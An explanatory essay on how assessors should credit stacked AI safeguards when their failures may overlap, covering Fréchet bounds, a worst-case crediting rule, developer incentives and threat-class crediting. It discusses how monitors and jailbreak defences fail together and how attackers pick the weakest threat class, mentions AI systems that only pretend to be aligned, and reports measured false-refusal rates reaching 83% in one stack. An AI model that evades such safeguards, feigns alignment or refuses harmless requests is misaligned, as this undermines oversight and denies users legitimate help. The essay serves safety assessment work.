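# Does crediting AI safeguards by worst-case dependence remove the incentive to add layers?

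## How a stack of safeguards is credited when dependence is unknown

AI developers commonly put several safeguards between a harmful request and the harm it could do. A classifier screens user input, a filter with fixed rules blocks certain outputs or actions, and a human reviewer checks what is about to take effect. Each measure that can stop a harmful request or action is a *safeguard layer*. Layers form a *stack* when harm occurs only if all of them miss. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one safeguard fails.

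The *credit* given to a stack of safeguards, or to one of its layers, is the reduction in risk that an assessor attributes to it when deciding what to permit. The assessor may be a regulator who can withhold permission to deploy, a company's internal safety board deciding on a release, or an insurer setting a premium. Layering is a very old idea, but the question of how much credit layers should get has had little attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

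A second layer adds protection only by stopping cases that the first lets through. It may stop most of them or none, and an assessor who has only seen tests of each layer on its own cannot tell which.

### Credited risk and true risk

An example stack has three layers: a classifier (A), a rule filter (B) and a human reviewer (C). A layer's *miss probability* is the chance that it fails to stop a harmful request it receives. This is 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C, so out of 1,000 typical harmful requests, A misses 50, B 100 and C 200.

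The *joint miss probability* is the chance that every layer misses the same harmful case. Its actual value is the *true risk*, and the value the assessor writes down is the *credited risk*. The two can easily differ, because the counts 50, 100 and 200 don't determine how many of the 1,000 requests get past every layer. If the credited risk is too low, the assessor permits a system more dangerous than the assessment states, and if it is too high, the developer gets no recognition for real protection.

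The usual approach is to assume that the layers miss independently and multiply their miss rates: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one request in 1,000. The method is appealing because the combined rate shrinks quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a set of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten of the weaker techniques are independent, the probability that they all fail is one in 10 billion. This result depends on the independence assumption, which the paper states openly.

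To see what the assumption commits an assessor to, write the joint miss probability in a form that is always exact:

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

Assuming independence sets the second factor to 0.10 and the third to 0.20. This means B stops 90% of the requests that got past A, just as it stops 90% of requests in general. But the requests that got past A are the hard ones, and an attacker may have written them to evade every kind of filter. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for AI guardrails, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons why layers fail together. In a seven-layer jailbreak defence discussed in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), the measured rate of joint misses exceeded the product of the layers' individual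 miss rates.

### The limits on joint failure

An assessor who declines to assume anything about overlap can still say something. For n layers with miss probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n layers miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues trace part of the result to George Boole in 1854 and credit Fréchet with proving in 1935 that the limits are the tightest possible without information about dependence (*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Sandia National Laboratories, 2004).

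The upper bound takes two lines to prove:

1. Whenever all n layers miss a case, layer i misses it, so P(all miss) ≤ pᵢ for every i.
2. The smallest of the pᵢ is one of those ceilings, so P(all miss) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Layer i stops a harmful case with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that at least one layer stops it is at most the sum of those terms, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The chance that every layer misses it is therefore at least (p₁ + … + pₙ) − (n − 1), which is the lower bound. This bound rarely matters for safeguards because it is above zero only when the layers on average miss more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of harmful cases, or two thirds with three layers.

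For A, B and C, the lower bound is max(0, 0.35 − 2) = 0 and the upper bound is 0.05, and both are possible. The 50, 100 and 200 missed requests add up to only 350, so they could be 350 different requests out of the 1,000, and then nothing would get past the whole stack. The stack reaches the upper bound only if all three safeguards miss the same 50 requests.

### Nested misses

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests are ordered from hardest to easiest to catch, and that A misses the first 50, B the first 100 and C the first 200. Every request that gets past A also gets past B and C, so adding them to A does not reduce the joint miss probability. It stays at 50 in 1,000, or 0.05, which is the upper bound.

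Statisticians call this arrangement *comonotonic*, short for "commonly monotonic". *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) defines random quantities as comonotonic when each is an increasing function of a single common factor, which here is how easy a request is to catch. If a layer scores 0 when it misses a request and 1 when it stops one, each layer's score switches from 0 to 1 at some point as requests get easier to catch, and the layers differ only in where they switch. The paper shows that this condition is equivalent to the minimum formula, and that such an arrangement exists whatever the individual probabilities are. Testing layers one at a time therefore cannot rule out nesting, however precisely it measures the 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

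The worst case requires only that A's 50 requests lie inside both B's 100 and C's 200. B's and C's remaining requests can overlap by any amount, so full nesting isn't necessary.

The correlation between two layers is also an unreliable warning sign. When three yes-or-no variables have the same probability, nested outcomes mean a correlation of exactly 1, according to *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2025). When the probabilities differ, the maximum correlation is lower. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 have a correlation of at most 0.831, even when one event lies wholly inside the other. By the same formula, the correlation between the misses of A and C cannot exceed about 0.46. An assessor who saw 0.46 in a test report might take it for moderate overlap, when it would mean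 that C had stopped none of the requests that A let through.

In the nested picture, every layer ranks requests by difficulty in the same order. A classifier, a rule filter and a person probably don't rank them identically, so the true risk of A, B and C is likely below 0.05. However, Ferson and colleagues remark that engineered components from a single vendor, or with the same service history, may be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one base model seem comparable.

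### The worst-case rule

Under the *worst-case rule*, an assessor who doesn't know the dependence between the layers credits the stack with the upper bound, which is the lowest miss probability among them. For A, B and C, the credited risk is 0.05, fifty times the figure under independence. This is equivalent to setting every factor after A's to one in the exact formula above.

If the developer adds a fourth layer, that layer's *marginal credit* is the resulting fall in credited risk.

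| Stack | Credited risk if the assessor assumes independence | Credited risk under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C and a fourth layer at 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C and a fourth layer at 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

Adding a fourth layer with a miss rate of 0.05 leaves the credited risk at 0.05, so its marginal credit is zero. It misses 50 requests in 1,000, and the assessor can't rule out that they are the same 50 that A misses. A fourth layer with a miss rate of 0.02 misses only 20, so at most 20 requests can get past all four layers. The credited risk falls to 0.02, and the marginal credit is 0.03. In general, the marginal credit is the old best layer's miss rate minus the new layer's, or zero if the new layer is no better.

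The rule looks severe when deployment depends on meeting a threshold. Suppose the assessor permits deployment only if the joint miss probability is 0.01 or less. A, B and C pass easily if the assessor assumes they are independent, but they fail under the worst-case rule. So does every other stack, however many layers it has, unless one layer is good enough to pass alone. The rule also reverses the comparison in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten techniques at 0.1 have a credited risk of 0.1, which is ten times that of the single technique at 0.01.

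Knowing a little about the dependence may not reduce the credited risk. Ferson and colleagues work out the case in which an analyst is confident only that two events are positively dependent, meaning that they coincide at least as often as independent events would. For A and B, this narrows the possible range from 0–0.05 to 0.005–0.05. The lower bound rises to the product of the two probabilities, but the upper bound, which determines the credited risk, stays the same. To reduce the upper bound, the assessor needs either evidence about how strong the dependence is or a formula that assumes some strength between the two extremes.

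### Stacks and chains

All of this concerns arrangements in which one working layer is enough. In a *chain*, every part must work, and the bounds change places.

Suppose a chain has three steps with failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and fails if any step fails. Its failure probability lies between 0.20, the largest of the three, and 0.35, their sum. If the steps fail independently, it is 0.316. Nested failures are the best case for a chain, because faults that strike the same requests spoil fewer requests in total. The worst case is failures that never coincide. A cautious assessor therefore uses the smallest failure probability for a stack and the sum for a chain.

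In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove that when every AI agent in a sequence has to succeed, positive dependence makes the sequence more reliable than the product of the agents' reliabilities. When the agents back each other up, the same dependence makes joint failure more likely than the product of their failure rates. They also show that if the dependence is unknown, a sequence of four agents that each succeed 75% of the time has a guaranteed joint success rate of zero. The worst-case rule for a stack of safeguards never reduces its credit to zero in this way, because the stack always keeps the credit of its best layer.

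Real safeguards mix the two forms, and it is easy to apply the wrong bound. A human reviewer is one layer but contains a chain, because the reviewer stops a harmful action only if a monitor flags it, the alert arrives in time and the reviewer then blocks it. If those steps fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, the cautious figure for the layer is their sum, 0.20, which could be how C's figure was derived. The assessor adds the failure probabilities of the steps within a layer, then takes the minimum across the layers in the stack.

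### R-BED

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a November preprint by Srivastava (2026), builds the upper bound into a procedure for authorising AI systems. The procedure assesses a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and controls. For two controls whose dependence is unknown, it prescribes the Fréchet interval, with the instruction "Use unless independence is demonstrated". The worked example has the same failure probabilities as B and C, 0.1 and 0.2, which give a joint failure probability anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

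Approval depends on the top of that interval because the approving authority compares residual risk, the risk that remains after credited controls, with a stated tolerance. The record must give residual risk as an upper bound or state explicitly that no estimate is possible. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the approving authority must be someone who owns neither the evaluation nor the business.

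R-BED departs from a pure worst-case rule by letting a developer show that two controls fail independently. The assessor treats them as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. This condition makes sense because one outage or adversarial input might disable both controls, and testing each one while the other works would never reveal that. Srivastava allows multiplying failure probabilities given evidence of independence, such as separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure.

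The framework also gives a single control no credit if it exists only on paper, and it counts a measured failure rate at the upper end of its confidence interval. Showing a low rate therefore takes a lot of testing. At 95% confidence, 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 0.10, 299 put it below 0.01, and 2,995 put it below 0.001. An assessor could confirm the independence figure for A, B and C directly, without a theory of dependence, by running 2,995 representative attacks against the whole stack, provided none succeeded.

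Srivastava, an independent researcher, developed the framework alone and states that none of its components has been empirically validated. The only worked example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds, uses invented figures throughout. Srivastava also concedes that the Fréchet bounds are wide, and that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. Seven hypotheses about the method remain untested, including that its rules would block decisions experts judge unsupported without blocking many that experts would approve.

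## The incentive objection, premise by premise

Under the worst-case rule, most added layers earn no credit, yet the developer still has to pay for them. A critic can turn these two facts into an argument that the rule makes AI systems less safe:

1. The worst-case rule credits a stack with the miss probability of its best layer and nothing more.
2. A new layer that is not the new best therefore has zero marginal credit.
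3. Layers cost money, cause delay and produce *false refusals*, which are harmless requests that the system turns away.
4. Developers add layers largely to gain credit.
5. Added layers lower the true risk.

The conclusion is that developers under the rule leave out layers that would have helped, so the true risk stays higher than necessary.

Premise 1 restates the rule, and premise 2 follows by arithmetic except in some special cases. The other three premises are claims about the world, and the argument needs all of them. Even without credit, developers would add layers that were free or that they wanted for other reasons. And nobody is worse off without layers that would have stopped nothing.

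### Duplicate and diverse layers

Adding a layer cannot raise the joint miss probability as long as the other layers keep working as before, because any case that gets past four layers has also got past the first three. If the new layer stops a share *s* of the harmful cases that get past the existing layers, a true risk of *q* becomes *q*(1 − *s*).

For a *duplicate layer*, which misses almost exactly the cases that another layer already misses, *s* is close to zero. Zero credit is right for such a layer, and a developer who leaves it out saves money without reducing safety. Premise 5 therefore holds only for layers with some *diversity*, meaning they miss different cases from the layers already in place. Duplicate and diverse layers can look the same when tested separately, so both get zero credit. The objection concerns the diverse layers that developers leave out as a result.

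### What layers cost

A human reviewer earns a salary and delays every action under review. A classifier uses computing power on every request. False refusals are harder to price, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measures how quickly they build up.

They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight language model:

- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
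- two probes that read the language model's internal activations
- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- a system prompt that makes refusal more likely
- a component that queries the model with several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

They then sent 100 harmless prompts, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one. They counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined it.

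With no safeguards, the model refused 8% of the 100 prompts. The system prompt raised the refusal rate to 39%, more than any other single safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one of them refused 60% of the prompts. With all seven running together, the refusal rate was 83%.

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through, so the combined false refusal rate is lower when the layers refuse the same requests. Here the combined rate was 0.60, but it would have been 0.81 if the seven layers had refused independently. This complicates the objection, because a layer that refuses different harmless prompts from the other layers adds more to the total than one that refuses the same prompts. If layers that catch different attacks also tend to refuse different customers, developers have the most commercial reason to leave out the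 layers that are most valuable for safety.

The rise from 0.60 to 0.83 has a separate cause. The assembled stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the system prompt and the voting component change what the model generates, so the probes read activations that the other safeguards have altered. Premise 5's condition that existing layers keep working as before can therefore fail in practice.

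These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the test prompts resembled harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable safeguards to block only 1% of a separate collection of general instructions. The assembled stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which came from a benchmark of excessive refusal. The number of refusals added also varied widely between layers. The two text filters added none to the model's own 8 in 100, while the system prompt added 31. Premise 3 is secure as a general claim, but some layers add so few refusals that a developer would hardly notice them.

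### The developer's decision

Premise 4 is about motive, and a small model shows when the motive matters. In the model, a developer expects 100 harmful attempts against its product. A new layer costs 1 unit, counting money, delay and lost customers. It cuts the true joint miss probability from 0.05 to 0.02, so the expected number of successful attempts falls from 5 to 2.

Suppose each success costs the developer *L* units in lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, and the credit for the layer is worth *V* units to it. The layer then pays for itself when

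3*L* + *V* > 1.

Under the worst-case rule, *V* is zero if the layer is not the new best. A developer that bears a loss of 0.5 per success saves 1.5 by adding the layer, so it adds the layer anyway. One that bears a loss of 0.2 saves only 0.6, so it does not. Credit can change the decision only when the developer bears less than one third of a unit per success. The developer that bears 0.2 would need credit worth more than 0.4 to add the layer.

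Now suppose that each success does 2 units of harm in total, including harm to the developer. The layer prevents 6 units of harm at a cost of 1, so leaving it out is bad for society in either case. The second developer leaves it out because most of the harm falls on other people. That gap between private and total harm exists whatever rule the assessor uses. Credit can close it, as can liability and fines, which raise *L*. The fair complaint against the worst-case rule is that it makes credit unavailable for most layers.

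The developer also has to know that the layer works. If it thinks there is an even chance that the layer duplicates an existing one, the expected saving halves. The developer that bears 0.5 then expects to save 0.75 and leaves the layer out. Uncertainty about overlap therefore weakens the developer's own motive to add the layer as well as the credit for it, although a developer can run tests on its own stack that an outside assessor may never see.

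How much harm do AI companies actually bear? Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money through lost reputation or penalties, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. No assessor gives them credit, but they still invest up to the level

*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

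Here *b* is the accident cost that further safety training can reduce, *A* is how strongly a firm's profit responds to its costs, λ is the price of a unit of training data, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If β is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *bA*/λ, so quadrupling *b* doubles the investment. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals.

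The supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the main version of the model, it bears no accident costs and gains from safety only by charging higher access fees, so it collects just part of the benefit and may invest too little. Its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't get it because they bargain over fees separately. For safeguards, this suggests that premise 4 is more plausible for the company that trains a model than for the company that deploys it to customers and is blamed for accidents. The inference is loose because the results are theoretical and the firms in Tsoy's model buy training data rather than add layers.

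Existing practice also counts against a strong reading of premise 4. Developers have been adopting defence in depth even though nobody has settled what a layer is worth, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. They can't all be doing it for credit that no assessor has defined. But some may be anticipating future rules, and many of the layers they chose may be cheap.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic harm, which matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a single success could do damage worth many times the company's value, *L* stops rising while the total harm keeps growing. Private incentives are then weakest relative to the harm at stake, and permission to deploy may be the largest reward anyone can offer for an extra layer. Premise 4 is therefore weak for everyday failures such as bad advice or offensive output, but considerably stronger for the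 rare disasters that most concern regulators.

### Effort in the wrong place

The missing layer is the only loss considered so far. A rule that credits one kind of work can also draw effort away from another, which is a stronger objection.

Suppose the misses in the earlier stack are nested, so that the 50 harmful requests in 1,000 that A misses also get past B and C. The developer has engineers for only one project. They could improve A so that it misses 40 of those 50 requests and no others, or build a fourth layer, D, which misses 100 requests in 1,000 but only 10 of the 50 that currently get through.

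| Project | Credited risk afterwards | True risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Improve A from 0.05 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Add D, which misses 0.10 overall | 0.05 | 0.01 |

D prevents four times as much harm but gets no credit, because its overall miss rate is twice A's. D doesn't need to be independent of the other layers to prevent this much harm. It stops 90% of harmful requests in general but 80% of those that get past the other layers, so it too does worse on the hard cases.

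The developer in the earlier example bears 0.5 per success, faces 100 attempts and pays 1 for either project. Without credit, D prevents 4 successes and saves 2, for a net gain of 1. Improving A prevents 1 success and saves only 0.5, less than it costs, so the developer builds D. If an assessor uses the worst-case rule, improving A also lowers credited risk from 0.05 to 0.04. That reduction might be worth 2 to the developer, perhaps through a lower insurance premium. Improving A would then bring a net gain of 1.5, and the developer would choose it over D. The true risk would be 0.04, compared with 0.01 without the assessor.

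Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When someone has several tasks, pay not only makes them work harder but also directs their attention towards the tasks it rewards. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

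In one of their results, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor's cost depends only on the total attention given to the job. If the homeowner rewards punctuality at all, the contractor therefore attends only to punctuality, and the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This works because their contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, much as the developer that bears 0.5 per success builds D without credit.

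The homeowner's case is extreme. In a milder version, both tasks get some attention and the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how steeply the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. If extra work on diversity is worth four times as much as extra work on A, as in the example, the best reward for improving A is zero once *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ reaches one quarter.

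The objection depends on whether the tasks compete. If *C*₁₂ is zero, rewarding one task does not affect work on the other. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier, and the case for rewarding the measured task grows stronger. A developer with enough money for both projects would do both, since each pays for itself. Hiring more engineers would not remove all the competition, because users will tolerate only so much delay and so many false refusals. Some work may help both projects. The list of requests that A misses is useful for improving A, and the designers of D would need it too.

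*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* is about designing rewards, but an assessor has other duties. Improving A guarantees that at most 40 requests in 1,000 get through, whatever the other layers do. D offers no comparable guarantee to an assessor who knows only its overall miss rate. It is reasonable for that assessor to prefer improving A, even though the developer may have better information.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that researchers should often favour a technique whose failures differ from those of existing techniques over one that fails less often but in the same conditions. The formula *q*(1 − *s*) shows why, because a new technique affects the result only through the share of remaining cases it stops, not through its overall miss rate. In the example, improving A removes 20% of the remaining cases, while D removes 80%.

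The paper compares seven ways of training AI systems to be safe against seven conditions in which they might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or systems that only pretend to be aligned. Three methods that fit easily into current practice (learning from human feedback, from AI feedback, and from a weaker supervisor) share almost all of their failure conditions. The two methods with the fewest failure conditions by the paper's count, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of money or performance, which private laboratories are unlikely to accept, according to the paper. Avoiding shared failures doesn't always require a high tax, though. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, avoids five of the seven conditions with a moderate one. If the deployed safeguards with the lowest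 tax also tend to share their failures, developers already have an incentive to choose layers that fail together, and the worst-case rule gives them no reason to accept a higher tax for a layer that doesn't share those failures.

That assumption is very uncertain, because the comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and the paper calls it exploratory. It shows which conditions threaten which methods but doesn't estimate how often the methods would fail together. It also covers training methods but not monitoring, so it gives no direct evidence of how a classifier's misses overlap with a human reviewer's.

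### Pass marks

The developer in the last example gained from every fall in credited risk. An insurer might lower its premium with each fall, but permission to deploy usually depends only on whether the system meets the assessor's pass mark.

In this example, three developers each have one layer and are considering a second with a miss rate of 0.10 on harmful requests. The mark is the same as before, a credited risk of 0.01.

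| Miss probability of existing layer | Worst-case rule, after adding the layer | Independence assumed, after adding the layer | Does the choice of rule affect permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 (pass) | 0.001 (pass) | No |
| 0.05 | 0.05 (fail) | 0.005 (pass) | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.10 (fail) | 0.05 (fail) | No |

The developer at 0.01 already has permission, so more credit would not help it under any rule. If its stack also contained B and C, it could drop both and still pass, whether the assessor assumed independence or the worst case. The developer at 0.50 would earn a marginal credit of 0.40 under the worst-case rule, because the new layer would be its best, but it still would not get permission. Even if the assessor assumed independence, the developer would need a third layer.

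The objection therefore applies mainly to developers just short of the 0.01 threshold, like the one at 0.05, and even for them its conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Under the worst-case rule, this developer must get some layer down to 0.01 or stay off the market, so either the true risk is at most 0.01 or the system isn't deployed and harms nobody. An assessor who assumed independence would let it deploy even though the true risk could be as high as 0.05. The worst-case rule can leave true risk higher only if the product is in use either way, or if the second layer would have been diverse enough to bring the true risk below 0.01. A product already on the market when the assessment begins could meet the first condition.

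Schools provide evidence that people concentrate on cases near a pass mark. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach studied Chicago's public schools after local reforms in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002, both of which judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The results suggest that teachers moved their attention to pupils near the standard. A company with several products under assessment would be similarly tempted to work on whichever was closest to passing.

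A minimum standard can also be too low to have any effect. In Tsoy's model, firms invest more only when the standard is higher than what they already do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can even reduce one company's spending when two companies share the work. One develops a general model, and the other adapts it for a particular use. If only the second has to meet a safety standard, the developer can cut its own spending and leave the other company to make up the difference.

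In the simplest version of their model, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally, then without regulation the developer takes safety to 1 and the second company raises it to 2. If a regulator requires the second company to reach 1.8, the developer can invest nothing, and the second company will still comply because it makes a small profit even when it does all the work itself. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid this and improve safety. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost curve and its lack of direct competition between the firms that adapt the AI model.

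Some regulators might prefer to reward developers for exceeding the safety threshold. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that compliance costs money, so a company that gains only permission has no reason to do more than the minimum. It proposes comparing approved models in random pairs and giving the safer one a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In the paper's theoretical model, companies then exceed the threshold, and in its experiments the scheme raised compliance by 20% compared with simpler rules.

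The scheme ranks models by a single compliance score, so the choice of score would determine which work the scheme encouraged. If the score were credited risk under the worst-case rule, the developer that improved A to 0.04 would rank above an otherwise identical rival that added D, even though the rival's system would let through a quarter as many harmful requests.

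## When an added layer earns credit even under the worst-case rule

Under premise 2, a layer earns credit only if it becomes the new best. So far "best" has meant the lowest miss rate across all harmful requests. But a layer that does poorly on average may still be the best available against one kind of harmful request. If an assessor applies the worst-case rule to each kind separately, such a layer can earn credit without anyone assuming independence.

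### Crediting by threat class

Suppose half of all harmful requests are plainly worded and half are disguised, for example by encoding the text. These are two *threat classes*, groups of harmful cases that the assessor defines in advance and tests separately. One classifier handles plain requests well, and another does the same for disguised ones.

| | Miss rate, plain requests | Miss rate, disguised requests | Miss rate, all requests |
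|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Layer 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Lowest in the column | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

An assessor who sees only the last column has to assume that both layers miss the same 160 requests in 1,000. The credited risk is then 0.16, the same as for layer 1 alone, so layer 2 earns no credit. An assessor who also sees the class figures knows that layer 1 misses only 10 of the 500 plain requests and layer 2 misses only 10 of the 500 disguised ones, so at most 20 requests get past both. The credited risk falls to 0.02, and layer 2 earns a marginal credit of 0.14.

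That worst-case figure is even lower than the 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 an assessor would get by assuming independence and multiplying the overall rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe the same method for safety systems that run two differently written programs side by side. They report that when the method was applied to published data from an experiment on fault-tolerant software, the class-by-class upper limit on joint failure was also lower than the product of the two programs' overall failure rates for some patterns of use.

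### Why the credited risk cannot rise

Let *w*ₖ be the share of harmful cases in class *k*, and *p*ᵢₖ the probability that layer *i* misses a case in that class. Every harmful case belongs to exactly one class, so layer *i*'s overall miss probability is *P*ᵢ = Σₖ *w*ₖ*p*ᵢₖ.

1. The Fréchet upper bound applies within each class, so the joint miss probability in class *k* is at most minᵢ *p*ᵢₖ.
2. Weighting the classes and adding them gives P(all miss) ≤ Σₖ *w*ₖ minᵢ *p*ᵢₖ.
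3. For any layer *j*, the lowest miss probability in a class is at most *p*ⱼₖ. The sum in step 2 is therefore at most Σₖ *w*ₖ*p*ⱼₖ, which is *P*ⱼ.
4. Step 3 holds for every layer, including the one with the lowest overall miss probability.

Together these steps give

P(all miss) ≤ Σₖ *w*ₖ minᵢ *p*ᵢₖ ≤ minⱼ *P*ⱼ.

The two upper limits are equal only if a single layer is best, or equal best, in every class. If *b*ₖ is the lowest existing miss probability in class *k* and a new layer misses *n*ₖ there, the new layer's marginal credit is

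Σₖ *w*ₖ max(0, *b*ₖ − *n*ₖ).

Littlewood and colleagues observe that the class-by-class limit may be the lower one when the two programs' reliabilities are negatively correlated across classes. The formula requires only that the new layer beat the existing layers in one class, which is a weaker condition.

This changes the earlier choice between improving A and building D, because the developer now earns more credit for building D, which prevents more harm. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests are in an uncommon language, and that A misses 45 of them but only 5 of the other 900. B and C do no better in either class, because they miss everything A misses. D works equally well in every language, missing 10 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. At most 15 requests can get past the whole stack, 10 in the uncommon language and 5 others, so D cuts the credited risk from 0.05 to 0.015, while improving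 A cuts it only to 0.04.

Older models of software diversity described what to expect on average from two independently written programs, but an assessor has to judge a particular stack. Popov and Strigini (1998) addressed this problem in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, using failure rates that vary between classes of input. In later work with two co-authors, they found that such rates sometimes give narrower limits than other methods.

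### Attackers who choose the class

A weighted sum is useful only if the mix of threats stays roughly constant, and attackers can change it. Srivastava points out that the rate of attempted misuse responds to a system's controls, so results hold only for the version and the attacker effort that the evaluators tested. A cautious assessor can suppose that every attacker picks the class in which the stack is weakest. The credited risk is then

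maxₖ minᵢ *p*ᵢₖ.

If the developer has only layer 1, attackers disguise every request and the figure is 0.30. With both layers, the figure is 0.02 whichever class they choose. Layer 2's marginal credit doubles from 0.14 to 0.28, and the assessor no longer needs to know the mix of threats.

The calculation still assumes that attackers use typical cases from their chosen class. Attackers who study both layers may find disguised requests that defeat both far more often than 2% of the time.

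### An example from measured safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* gives figures for two real safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. One is a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other is a DeepSeek language model that judges each proposed action. Both were tested on 431 actions that they should have stopped, drawn from a broad collection and a specialised one covering areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with referral to a human counted as a catch.

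| | Broad collection (344 actions) | Specialised collection (87 actions) | Both (431 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the rules | 21 (0.061) | 46 (0.529) | 67 (0.155) |
| Missed by the DeepSeek judge | 36 (0.105) | 5 (0.057) | 41 (0.095) |
| Most that both could miss | 21 | 5 | 26 (0.060) |

Pooling the collections would give the rules no credit, because the judge has the lower overall miss rate. Treating each collection as a separate class cuts the credited risk from 0.095 to 0.060. That is still cautious, since the published correlation between the two safeguards implies that both missed the same 9 actions, a rate of 0.021. If an attacker picks the worse collection, adding the rules lowers the credited risk from 0.105 to 0.061.

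Sampling error weakens the case for the rules but doesn't remove it. If the assessor uses upper confidence limits that give 95% confidence in each final figure, the pooled figure becomes about 0.12 and the class figure about 0.10. A more serious problem is that the developers had added rules when cases in the broad collection exposed gaps. The rate of 0.061, on which the rules' credit depends, may therefore make them look better than they are.

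### How class figures can mislead

The assessor needs to define the classes before testing and be able to tell which class a case belongs to without knowing which layers missed which cases. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, notes that software testers often divide inputs by the function each input invokes or the code it runs. For AI safeguards, natural divisions include the type of harm, the language and the attack technique.

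Suppose instead that the developer draws the classes after seeing the results, putting every test case that layer 1 caught in one class and every case it missed in the other. The lowest miss rate in the first class is zero, and in the second it is layer 2's miss rate on those cases. The weighted sum equals the joint miss rate in the test. But nobody can tell in advance which class a new request belongs to, so the division adds no evidence about future requests.

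Cutting the classes down to single cases has the same result. Each layer either misses the case or stops it, so the minimum is 1 only if every layer misses, and the sum again equals the observed joint miss rate. *Modelling software design diversity* derives the exact joint failure rate for two programs whose response to every possible input is known, but describes such complete knowledge as unrealistic. With a finite test, the assessor has measured joint misses directly and needs as many cases as direct measurement requires.

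A developer can also get credit for luck when each class has few test cases. Suppose it runs two copies of one classifier with a true miss rate of 0.10 in every class. It tests each copy on a separate set of 20 cases per class and reports the lower miss rate for each class. The reported rate averages about 0.063, so the duplicate appears to have reduced the risk by more than a third. Testing both copies on the same cases would remove this error, because their results would match. When the layers differ, the assessor can require the developer to name in advance which layer it relies on in each class.

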